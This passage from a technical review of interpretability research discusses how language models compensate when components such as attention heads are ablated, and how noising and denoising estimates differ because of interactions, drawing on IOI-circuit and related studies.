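They then searched again for heads that directly affect the logits, this time with the name movers ablated. Several heads that had made small positive contributions were now the main contributors. The negative name movers, which normally lower the logit difference, had weakened, and one of them (10.7) now raised it.

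Wang and colleagues named eight of the newly important heads backup name movers. They used an arbitrary cut-off, taking every head with an effect above 2% that did not already belong to another group. The eight heads behave differently from one another in the intact model. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) look much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, and head 11.2 favours the subject, which is the wrong answer.

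To check that each head belonged in the circuit, they looked for a group of other heads whose removal would expose its contribution. They mean-ablated everything outside the circuit throughout. With two of the name movers removed, the logit difference was 1.91, and removing the third raised it to 2.11. Removing six of the backup heads one after another then lowered it to 0.81, with each removal lowering it by 0.12 to 0.42. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 contributed only 0.04 each, and this was visible only after all the name movers and negative name movers had been removed.

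Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible. Dropout is a training method that randomly sets some activations to zero, so it could reward a network for keeping spare components.

### Compensation between layers

The dropout explanation is at best incomplete, because McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. They used a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest. They ablated one whole attention layer or MLP at a time, replacing its output at the last token with its output on other prompts.

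For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer did less damage than losing its direct effect alone would have done. This was unexpected, because an ablation might also disrupt later layers and so add to the damage.

To find out where the difference came from, they measured every later layer's direct effect on the logit before and after the ablation. The compensatory effect of ablating the attention in layer $k$ is the sum of the changes:

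$$CE_k = \sum_{l > k} \Delta DE(\text{attention}_l) + \sum_{l \ge k} \Delta DE(\text{MLP}_l).$$

Here $\Delta DE$ is a layer's direct effect in the ablated run minus its direct effect in the clean run. The MLP sum starts at $k$ because a layer's MLP comes after its attention. In the small network above, the compensatory effect of removing $A$ is 2, the amount by which $B$ rises. If the final scaling factor stays fixed, the compensatory effect is the indirect effect with its sign reversed.

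The relation between an attention layer's direct effect and the compensatory effect depended on the layer's depth. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect, but early layers have almost no direct effect to restore. The last layers have few layers after them that could compensate. In the layers between, the direct and compensatory effects were closely related, most of all at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variance. Compensation was only partial, with a slope of less than 1 at every layer after the thirteenth. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

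Later attention layers and later MLPs both helped make up for ablations. When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention in layer 18 on one prompt, the attention in layer 20 became much more important, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs often lower the logit of the model's top prediction, and they lowered it less after the ablation. The MLPs' share of the response grew with the depth of the ablated layer, and after ablations at layer 23 they accounted for almost all of it.

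McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component accidentally, which would favour robust networks even without dropout. They studied only one kind of prompt. They also replaced the output of a whole attention layer, which disturbs many heads at once, so their results do not show whether losing a single head would cause the same response.

### Single heads on ordinary text

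Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated heads one at a time on general text. They ran Pythia-1B, an open language model, on a million tokens of its own training data, and ran similar tests on smaller Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}},$$

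where the logit is that of the correct next token. Suppose a head directly contributes 0.5 to that logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. On those tokens, many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair. It was usually partial, and it varied so much between tokens that no simple rule, such as a fixed percentage, described even a single head. On some tokens, the correct token's logit was higher after the ablation than before.

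Self-repair appeared even for heads in Pythia-1B's last layer. Pythia computes each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so only the final layer norm comes after these heads. It enlarges the remaining terms if the ablation shortens the residual stream.

For example, suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 1 of it, and removing the head makes the norm enlarge the remaining 9 by 2%. The logit becomes 9.18, so it falls by 0.82 instead of 1.

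A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it tends to shorten the stream. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, LayerNorm enlarged the remaining terms on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Choosing tokens on which the head strongly favours the right answer exaggerates the effect, since other components probably favour that answer too.

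Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer norm typically makes up for about 30% of the direct effect lost when a head is ablated. They treat this as a rough indication because the fractions were so erratic that they had to clip them to between 0% and 100%. The figure could therefore partly mean that in 30% of cases the norm restored more than the whole direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda also found individual neurons that contribute to self-repair. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ in response. Ablating the head removes both terms, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the final MLP and looked at the neuron that contributed most to the repair on each token. This neuron usually lowered the correct logit in the clean run and lowered it less after the ablation.

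A few neurons can produce much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the single most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons responded on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly, in directions that largely cancelled out.

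These results concern only the repair of direct effects. A head that works by changing where later heads attend may have no direct effect to restore, so the study doesn't show whether the model can compensate when that head is ablated.

### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain how one such opposing component works. They studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers, on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In general, the head attends to a word in the context that the model is about to repeat, and suppresses it.

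The head's weights fit this description. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to the token puts it among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. McDougall and colleagues removed everything except this mechanism from the head's direct effect, and what remained accounted for 76.9% of the difference the head makes to the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence. They did not work out exactly when the head suppresses a word or by how much.

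Copy suppression produces self-repair without any dedicated backup. In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", and the negative name movers lower its logit in response. If a researcher ablates the name movers, the negative name movers have less of a prediction to suppress, so they lower the logit less. McDougall and colleagues added up the changes in later heads' contributions after this ablation and found that the two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the repair.

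When a name mover copies "Mary", negative name movers attend more to "Mary" and backup name movers attend less to it. Ablating the name mover reverses both changes, so the backup heads copy the name more and the negative heads suppress it less, both of which raise the logit of "Mary".

The two kinds of head also seem to respond to different information. McDougall and colleagues removed the direction that raises the logit of "Mary" from the name movers' output, then fed the resulting change to the later heads' queries. This had little effect on most backup heads, so these heads must respond mainly to something else in the name movers' output, which the researchers did not identify.

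Suppressors can also compensate for one another. Once head 10.7 has lowered a word's logit, the other negative name mover, head 11.10, has less to suppress. Ablating head 10.7 therefore makes head 11.10 suppress more, which explains up to half of head 10.7's indirect effect on the model's loss.

### Ablation as a dose

A deletion tests a later component's response at only one altered value, so it cannot show whether the response is gradual or sudden. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the size of the intervention. They asked four instruction-tuned models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact.

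In each model, they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. For a core neuron, let $a$ be its activation on one statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. They set the neuron to

$$\frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its clean value, at 0 it is halfway between the two statements, and at −1 it has the partner's value.

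They then measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict at each dose. To do this, they overwrote it with its value on the partner statement at the same dose and recorded how much the model's preference for the right verdict fell. This measures a total effect, so it can also detect components that act through others. The components were single neurons, single channels of attention heads, and similar directions in the weights. For most of them, the contribution $E$ followed a straight line:

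$$E = own + \gamma\lambda.$$

The constant $own$ is what the component contributes when the core carries no information about the answer. The slope $\gamma$ measures how strongly its contribution depends on the core. If $\gamma$ is negative, the component is a "counterweight" whose contribution rises as the core's signal weakens.

One neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 in the clean model, summed over the true and false statements, and about 1.1 at $\lambda = -1$. It changed from opposing the right verdict to supporting it. This could happen without any change in the neuron's role, because at $\lambda = -1$ the core pushes towards the wrong verdict, so a neuron that opposes the core supports the right one.

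Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16, which Ahmad and colleagues call "relays", had positive slopes. A component with a positive slope may compute something new from the core's signal, although "relay" usually suggests one that only passes information on. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then tested them at ½ and −½. The lines predicted these results with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

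The dose also helps explain why ordinary ablations give such variable results. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The formula becomes $2 + \lambda$ for the true statement, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and goes well past the partner's value. For the false statement the formula becomes $2 - \lambda$, so zero is a dose of +2, which doubles the neuron's usual signal. Mean ablation is close to a dose of 0 on average, but not on every prompt.

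Using 50 pairs of statements in each of three models, Ahmad and colleagues found that layer norm accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the later components' contributions. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30% because the interventions differ. Removing a head's whole output tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, whereas exchanging the value of one or two neurons doesn't necessarily do so.

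### Backup or released opposition

Self-repair could mean that a spare component switches on when another is ablated, or that a component was already opposing the other, as a counterweight, and the ablation removed that opposition. Ahmad and colleagues argue for the second explanation in general, including for the IOI task. They could apply their method to ten heads of the IOI circuit. Seven followed the straight-line law, and all seven were counterweights.

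The evidence that later components compensate by lowering the answer's logit less after an ablation is strongest for those that lower it in the intact model, such as the negative name movers, the late MLPs in Chinchilla and the opposing neurons in Pythia. This kind of compensation doesn't require a mechanism for detecting the ablation.

The backup name movers are harder to explain this way, because they go from contributing little to copying the answer. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components work by iterative inference, with each layer improving the current prediction in whatever way is still needed. Several heads could then be able to copy the name, and the earliest one to do it would also signal that the name has been copied. If a researcher ablates that head, the later ones still receive the signal to copy.

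Some evidence supports iterative inference. The backup heads copy names on ordinary text even when nothing is ablated. In the IOI task, they also started copying names when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But Rushing and Nanda saw no sign of self-repair for previous token heads or induction heads, so iterative inference can't describe every head.

A component that contributes nothing in the intact model may still have a fixed, gradual response, so iterative inference does not require a sudden switch. In the small network, $B = 2 - A$ contributes nothing in the clean run but responds in proportion to every change in $A$. Rushing and Nanda found something similar in GPT-2 medium, where adding a head's own output to its input lowered the head's direct effect in proportion to the amount added.

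The straight lines in the dose experiments are also evidence for a gradual response, but they are averages over roughly 500 pairs of statements per model. If a neuron switched on suddenly at a different dose for each pair, the average could still look smooth. The experiments cover only one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical. The response flattens and the law no longer holds beyond a dose of −1, a range where zero ablation can fall.

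A gradual response that exists before any ablation therefore seems the better explanation for the suppressors and for most of the components in the true-or-false task. The results for the seven IOI heads suggest the same explanation for the backup name movers, but it isn't clear what these heads respond to. "Opposition" can also be misleading, because some of the counterweights contribute almost nothing in the intact model, even though they are already sensitive to the core.

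### What a null result means

If ablating a component has no effect, the model can produce the measured output without the component's usual activation, on those prompts and with that replacement value. The component may still contribute to the output in the intact model. The name movers, for example, write the answer even though the model does almost as well without them.

A large direct effect also doesn't show whether later components make up for an ablation. In the small network with the eraser, $A$ has a direct effect of 2, but the eraser cancels it before the final output. A researcher who finds a large direct effect and no total effect has to examine the later components. They are erasing the contribution if they already cancel it in the clean run, and making up for its loss if they begin to contribute only after the ablation.

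In that second case, McGrath and colleagues ask whether to credit the layer that performs the function in the intact network or the layers that would take over if it were ablated. They suggest turning to theories of actual causation, which deal with cases such as a stone breaking a bottle that a second stone would otherwise have broken a moment later.

Partial self-repair is a smaller problem if the aim is only to find the important components. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still rank highest even if ablation understates their effects. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified. To reduce artefacts, Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the layer norm, patching individual paths instead of whole components, or avoiding zero ablation.

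Redundant components have to be ablated in groups. If either of two identical circuits is enough to produce the answer, the behaviour disappears only when both are ablated. But no one can test every group in a large circuit, since even the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. For some sets, the circuit's logit difference and the model's then differed by as much as 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's original logit difference. Even with the backup name movers included, the circuit does not fully predict how the model behaves when some of the circuit's heads are removed.

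## Interaction between a component and the rest of the model

Self-repair is one case of a more general problem, in which a component's effect can depend on what the other components are doing. The rest of the model processes the clean prompt in a noising experiment and the corrupted prompt in a denoising experiment. If the component's effect depends on the rest of the model, the two experiments give different results, and the difference is the interaction.

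### Four runs of the model

The derivation needs only four forward passes: the clean run $Y(a)$, the corrupted run $Y(a')$, the denoising run $Y(a', M(a))$ and the noising run $Y(a, M(a'))$. The pure indirect effect (PIE), which goes through the component, is the output of the denoising run minus that of the corrupted run. The pure direct effect (PDE), which goes around it, is the output of the noising run minus that of the corrupted run. Subtracting both from the total effect leaves

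$$TE - PIE - PDE = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a') = INT,$$

and therefore $TE = PIE + PDE + INT$.

Denoising measures PIE. Noising measures $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$, which equals $TE - PDE$. This is the total indirect effect (TIE), or $PIE + INT$. The noising estimate therefore includes the whole interaction, which the denoising estimate leaves out.

In the small network with $A = 2x$, $B = A \cdot x$ and $Y = A + B + x$, denoising $A$ raises the output by 2, while noising it lowers the output by 4. The difference of 2 is the interaction, and it comes from $B$. If we instead left $A$ clean and noised the paths around it, the output would fall from 5 to 2. That loss of 3 also includes the contribution of $B$, so the interaction depends as much on the rest of the network as on $A$.

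### Curvature and distance

The size of an interaction depends on the layers after the component. The residual stream that a head writes to is a sum $z = r + h$, where $h$ is the head's output and $r$ is everything else in the stream, including the outputs of the other heads in its layer. Let $\Psi(z)$ be the output that the remaining layers compute from $z$. When we switch the input from corrupted to clean, $h$ changes by a vector $\delta_M$ and $r$ by a vector $\delta_B$. In the four runs, we make neither change, only the change to $h$, only the change to $r$, or both.

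Denoising measures what $\delta_M$ does to the output before $\delta_B$ has happened, and noising measures what it does afterwards. If $\Psi$ is affine, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of the coordinates of $z$, the same step has the same effect from any starting point and the interaction is zero. If $\Psi$ is curved, the starting point matters. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$INT = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |INT| \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert\, \lVert \delta_B \rVert\, \max_{z} \lVert \nabla^2 \Psi(z) \rVert .$$

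Here $\nabla^2 \Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, which measures its curvature. The matrix $\bar{H}$ is the average of $\nabla^2 \Psi$ over the parallelogram whose corners are the values of $z$ in the four runs, and the maximum is over the same parallelogram.

The small network satisfies the formula exactly. Its output as a function of $A$ and $x$ is $A + Ax + x$, so the only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one, which is 1. The component changes by 2 and the input that bypasses it changes by 1, so the interaction is $2 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 = 2$.

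The interaction is zero if $\Psi$ is affine, but it can also be zero when $\Psi$ is not. This happens if the later layers respond nonlinearly to each change and then add the two responses, or if the change of input leaves either the component or its bypass unaffected.

The formula multiplies two changes together, so halving both cuts the interaction to about a quarter but the pure effect only to about half. The interaction should therefore be small, even relative to the other effects, when the clean and corrupted prompts produce similar activations. To check how distance affects the interaction, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activations of six IOI heads from their clean to their corrupted values. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

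This helps explain why Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects of attention nearly added up to the total effect. Their edit changed only "she" to "he". For every head and every Winobias example, they compared the effect of the head's attention weights in the edited sentence with their effect in the original. A line fitted to the results had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, so the two effects were about equal on average. The line accounted for 78% of the variance, so there may still be interactions on individual examples.

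The small size of the effects probably helped too. Contributions to a ratio of probabilities multiply, which inflated the joint effect of the neurons but matters little when each contribution is small. If the direct route raises the ratio by 10% and the indirect route by 14%, both together raise it by 25.4%, which is close to the average in the attention experiment. The interaction is only the 1.4 percentage points above the sum of the two separate effects.

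Curvature also explains why some benchmarks don't reveal the errors caused by ignoring interactions. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, so researchers know the models' circuits in advance. It stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, so two changes can interact only if some operation reads both. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 compiled programs and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them. A method that ignores interactions can therefore do well on such models and still fail on a trained one.

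### Two rankings of the same heads

If the interaction is large, noising and denoising can give different results for which heads matter most. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of GPT-2 small by each estimate and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated.

| Task | Corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
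|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | The gender cue changed | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (completing "from the year 1732 to the year 17") | The first year's last two digits replaced by 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |

They attribute the pattern to how similar the two prompts are in meaning. The number of changed words would explain it poorly, because the greater-than prompts differ by only two digits and still give one of the lowest correlations. The bound depends on the distance between activations, which can be large even when only one token changes.

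The correlation was even lower in some larger models. It was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on IOI with unrelated names, and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on the greater-than task. These figures may exaggerate the disagreement, because a correlation over all heads gives the order of unimportant heads the same weight as the order of important ones. Larger models have many more heads, most of which probably do almost nothing on a given task, and the order of heads with tiny effects is largely noise.

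The disagreement among the important heads is still large. The table shows averages for nine heads from the IOI circuit over 1,000 pairs of prompts, where the corrupted prompt in each pair uses unrelated names.

| Head | Group | PIE (denoising) | INT | TIE (noising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 |
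| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Denoising ranks the three name movers first, second and third among the 144 heads, while noising ranks them 12th, 142nd and 10th. Taken alone, the noising result for head 9.6 would suggest that the head hurts performance on the task, since the model does better without it.

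Copy suppression is one likely reason for the gap. When we restore head 9.9's clean output in the corrupted run, the head adds "Mary" to the residual stream at END. The negative name movers lower the logit of a name they can attend to earlier in the prompt, but the corrupted prompt mentions only Alice, Bob and Charlie, so they have no "Mary" to attend to. The clean prompt does contain "Mary", and noising head 9.9 in the clean run triggers self-repair by both the negative name movers and the backup heads.

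The duplicate token, previous token and induction heads show the opposite pattern. Most have PIEs near zero, and interactions make up nearly all of their effect. These heads signal that a name has occurred before, and where. Restoring that signal in a prompt about Alice, Bob and Charlie might at most shift the name movers toward one of those names. It cannot much change the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Noising ranks all nine of these heads in the top 26, while denoising leaves out all of them except head 5.5, which is barely included at rank 19.

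Using a corrupted prompt closer to the original would not solve this. Swapping the two names makes the rankings nearly agree, but noising then fails to identify the induction heads. A name is still duplicated after the swap, so much of these heads' output stays the same, which is part of the reason the comparison avoids the interaction.

The heads in the last layer provide a further check on the curvature result. Only one MLP and the final layer norm come after them, so little of the model remains where effects could combine. Three heads of the IOI circuit are in that layer, and none of their interactions exceeds 0.021 in size, even though head 11.10 has a PIE of −0.849.

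### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda had already described the difference between noising and denoising in terms of logic gates. Suppose a component $C$ determines the output and reads two others, $A$ and $B$. In an AND gate, $C$ produces the answer only if both are clean. In an OR gate, one clean input is enough. If an output of 1 means the right answer and 0 the wrong one, the four runs for $A$ are:

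| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run with $A$ denoised | 0 | 1 |
| Clean run with $A$ noised | 0 | 1 |
| PIE | 0 | 1 |
| TIE | 1 | 0 |
| INT | 1 | −1 |

Noising $A$ changes the output of the AND gate but not the OR gate, where $B$ alone can produce the answer. Denoising $A$ restores the output of the OR gate but not the AND gate, which also needs $B$. Heimersheim and Nanda associate AND gates with components that depend on one another in series, and OR gates with redundant components such as backup heads.

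In the IOI results, the induction heads have the profile of an AND gate and head 9.9 is close to that of an OR gate, but the negative name movers fit neither. Their interaction is positive, like that of the induction heads, but their effect is harmful in both kinds of run, though somewhat less so in the clean one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that interaction is the underlying quantity and that AND and OR are two of the patterns it can produce.

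An interaction can also reverse the sign of an effect, which neither gate describes. In one epidemiological study that Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite, drinking alcohol was associated with more infections by the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people but with fewer in older ones.

A single interaction score also doesn't identify which other components are responsible. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that look the same when we patch whole components. In one, $A$ affects the output only through $B$. In the other, $A$ affects the output directly, and $B$ takes $A$'s output as input and strengthens or weakens the result. Only path patching can distinguish them, because a direct connection from $A$ to the output exists only in the second structure.

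### Interactions between heads

When researchers noise several components at once, the components can also interact with each other. For two heads or two groups of heads, $C$ and $D$, the combined loss in output is

$$\text{loss}(C \text{ and } D) = TIE(C) + TIE(D) + xINT(C, D).$$

The last term is the cross-interaction, the amount by which either group's effect changes when the other is already noised. Each group matters less without the other if this term is negative, and more if it is positive.

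The sign of the cross-interaction has the opposite meaning from the sign of INT. In the AND gate, noising $A$, noising $B$ and noising both each lower the output by 1, so the cross-interaction is −1. In the OR gate, noising either input alone doesn't change the output and noising both lowers it by 1, so the cross-interaction is +1.

With more than two components, every pair, triple and larger set has its own interaction term. Scores for single heads contain none of these terms, so they may not predict the effect of removing a whole circuit.

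Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while noising only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered it by 4.75. The model did better with every head noised than with only the circuit noised on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

The 118 heads outside the circuit explain this. With the circuit intact, noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they support the right name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52. Once the circuit has been noised, also noising the outside heads therefore changes the drop in logit difference by $1.44 - 2.52 = -1.08$. This means the logit difference rises by 1.08, so these heads push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is noised.

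This affects the usual test of a circuit, in which researchers ablate everything outside it and check how much of the behaviour remains. The loss of 1.44 came from that test, so it measures the effect of ablating the outside heads while the circuit is intact. It is only weak evidence of what those heads do when the circuit is not intact.

All 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, previous token or induction head have negative cross-interactions, as in an AND gate. The strongest, −0.503, is between heads 8.6 and 5.5. These interactions agree with the path patching results, in which the S-inhibition heads depend on position information from the earlier heads.

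All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive cross-interactions. Noising head 8.6 halves the harmful effects of the negative name movers, from −1.25 to −0.62 for head 10.7 and from −0.83 to −0.41 for head 11.10. These changes towards zero are increases, so the cross-interactions are positive even though the heads aren't redundant, as they would be in an OR gate. The negative name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads just as the S-inhibition heads depend on the induction heads, but the cross-interactions have opposite signs because S-inhibition heads help the model's performance and negative name movers harm it.

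*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) scores cooperation and redundancy separately, again on heads of the IOI circuit. Cooperation was strongest between induction and S-inhibition heads, with a score of 0.383 and a redundancy of only 0.003. Redundancy was strongest between duplicate token and induction heads, with a score of 0.226 and no cooperation. That makes sense, since both kinds of head give S-inhibition heads the position of the repeated name. Heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 had almost no effect when ablated alone but contributed substantially in pairs.

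### Backup heads that barely interact

Noising the name movers made only one of the four backup name movers that resemble name movers in the intact model more important. If backups take over when the name movers fail, all four should become more important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that head 10.6 gained 0.10, while the cross-interactions of the other three (heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) with the three name movers together were at most 0.02 in size.

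The heads that responded most look less like name movers. The effect of head 10.2, which copies both names, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The effect of head 11.2, which favours the wrong name in the intact model, rose from −0.36 to 0.24. The cross-interactions between all eight backup heads and the name movers total about 1.06, and these two heads account for roughly four fifths of that.

Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 have negative interactions with the rest of the model as a whole. The pairwise results show that at least most of this effect must come from something other than redundancy with the name movers. The sign of a head's interaction was a poor predictor of whether it would act as a backup.

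These results are consistent with the original discovery of the backup heads. Wang and colleagues selected heads by their direct effects after removing the name movers, whereas the cross-interaction compares total effects. A head could write more of the answer after the ablation while later heads offset the increase. The replacement values also differed, since one study used the average over many corrupted prompts and the other used a single corrupted prompt.

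The backup heads matter as a group. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they froze the backup heads at their original outputs, so they could not respond, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

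Gong and colleagues also use cross-interaction as a search method. They measure how much ablating each head changes the model's predictions, first in the intact model and then with a chosen set of heads removed, and rank the heads by how much this effect grows. They prove that the change in a head's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed set, including those that involve three or more heads. One comparison per head therefore gives the total but not the individual interactions.

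They scored the ranking by how often a randomly chosen documented backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. The score was 94%, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model. When they instead removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, the score fell to about 40%, worse than chance. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. Unlike Vaidyanathan and colleagues, they measured changes over the whole vocabulary instead of just the two names, so a head can rank high without changing the logit difference much.

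### Whether one estimate is the true contribution

Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe PIE as the effect that travels only through the component, which makes it tempting to regard PIE as the component's real contribution and the interaction as contamination. They show that PIE is a path-specific effect in which every path around the component carries the corrupted input.

Noising also gives a path-specific effect. It starts from the clean prompt and sends the corrupted input only along the paths through the component. Noising and denoising isolate the same paths but differ in what the other paths carry. Treating the pure indirect effect (PIE) as the component's true effect means treating the corrupted run as the natural setting. By that standard, the induction heads contribute almost nothing to a task for which the model depends on them.

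TIE has the advantage of describing the model on a prompt where the behaviour occurs. But it implies that head 9.6 harms the task, even though the head attends to the right name and copies it. Neither estimate gives sensible results for every head.

The choice of reference can reverse a conclusion. Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, give an example in which smoking raises blood pressure by the amount smoked, and the risk of heart disease is the amount smoked times the blood pressure. Under the standard decomposition, the whole harm of smoking goes through blood pressure if we start from a non-smoker, but the whole benefit of quitting bypasses blood pressure if we start from a smoker. The results differ because the entire effect is interaction, and the decomposition assigns all of it to one path or the other depending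 on the starting point.

One solution is to divide the change into tiny steps, split each step into a direct and an indirect part, and add up the parts. The result no longer depends on the direction of the change. In the smoking example, each path gets half. In the small network, the effect through $A$ becomes 3, halfway between the denoising result of 2 and the noising result of 4.

This divides the interaction between the two paths consistently, but it doesn't show that either path caused its share alone. The method is also awkward to apply to language models, because it requires a series of inputs that lead from one value to the other. No prompts lie between one about Mary and John and one about Alice and Bob, and a path through averages of their embeddings would use inputs that no text produces.

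The estimates measure different things. Noising measures what the model would lose on this prompt without the component's information, so a researcher who wants to break a behaviour needs the noising estimate. Denoising measures how much of the answer the component can supply when everything else lacks that information. This is the estimate to use when testing whether a component's output is enough to produce the behaviour.

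Vaidyanathan and colleagues similarly argue that the interaction is informative in itself, and they do not recommend removing it. A large interaction indicates that a component's effect depends on the prompt, and a cross-interaction can show that two mechanisms overlap even if they share no components. In the IOI circuit, the sign of the interaction is largely consistent within each group of heads. The name movers and the backup heads that resemble them have negative interactions, while the S-inhibition heads and the heads that feed into them have positive ones.

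That argument is convincing, but the consistency was visible only because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what each group does. The sign alone would group the induction heads with the negative name movers. Adding PIE separates them, since PIE is near zero for the induction heads and strongly negative for the negative name movers, but it still doesn't show which heads depend on which. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that measuring interactions cannot replace the search over groups of heads, but hope it can narrow that search.

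### Results beyond the IOI circuit

The derivation and the curvature formula apply to any transformer with smooth components, but the sizes and signs of the interactions in the IOI circuit may not carry over, because its heads fall into unusually distinct groups. If a model spreads a function over many components, each interaction mixes contributions from several mechanisms and is hard to interpret. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that researchers can't assume such modularity elsewhere.

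Even within the circuit, PIE varied widely from prompt to prompt. Its standard deviation exceeded the absolute value of its mean for 22 of the 26 heads. The averages are precise because they cover 1,000 pairs, but they may describe few individual prompts well.

Some evidence also comes from the greater-than task, which uses a different circuit in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had described the circuit's first few MLPs mostly as a chain in which each relies on those before it. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. A chain alone would produce a negative cross-interaction, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the functions of these two MLPs partly overlap.

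Gong and colleagues tested their search on induction heads in eight other models from six families. Adding the heads it selected to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads in all eight models, but it beat adding the model's next strongest induction heads in only five. They also compared their scores with how much each head repaired after an ablation, for four kinds of mechanism. The average rank correlation was only 0.12, so the method is far less reliable there than on the backup name movers.

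There is little evidence from larger models. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) measured non-negligible interactions between attention heads and MLPs in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but in only three instances. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablated heads and MLP neurons separately and together in several medical language models. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was about 24% smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which suggests that these overlap. The interactions in the other models were much smaller, and the study does not interpret them because it did not replicate the measurements.

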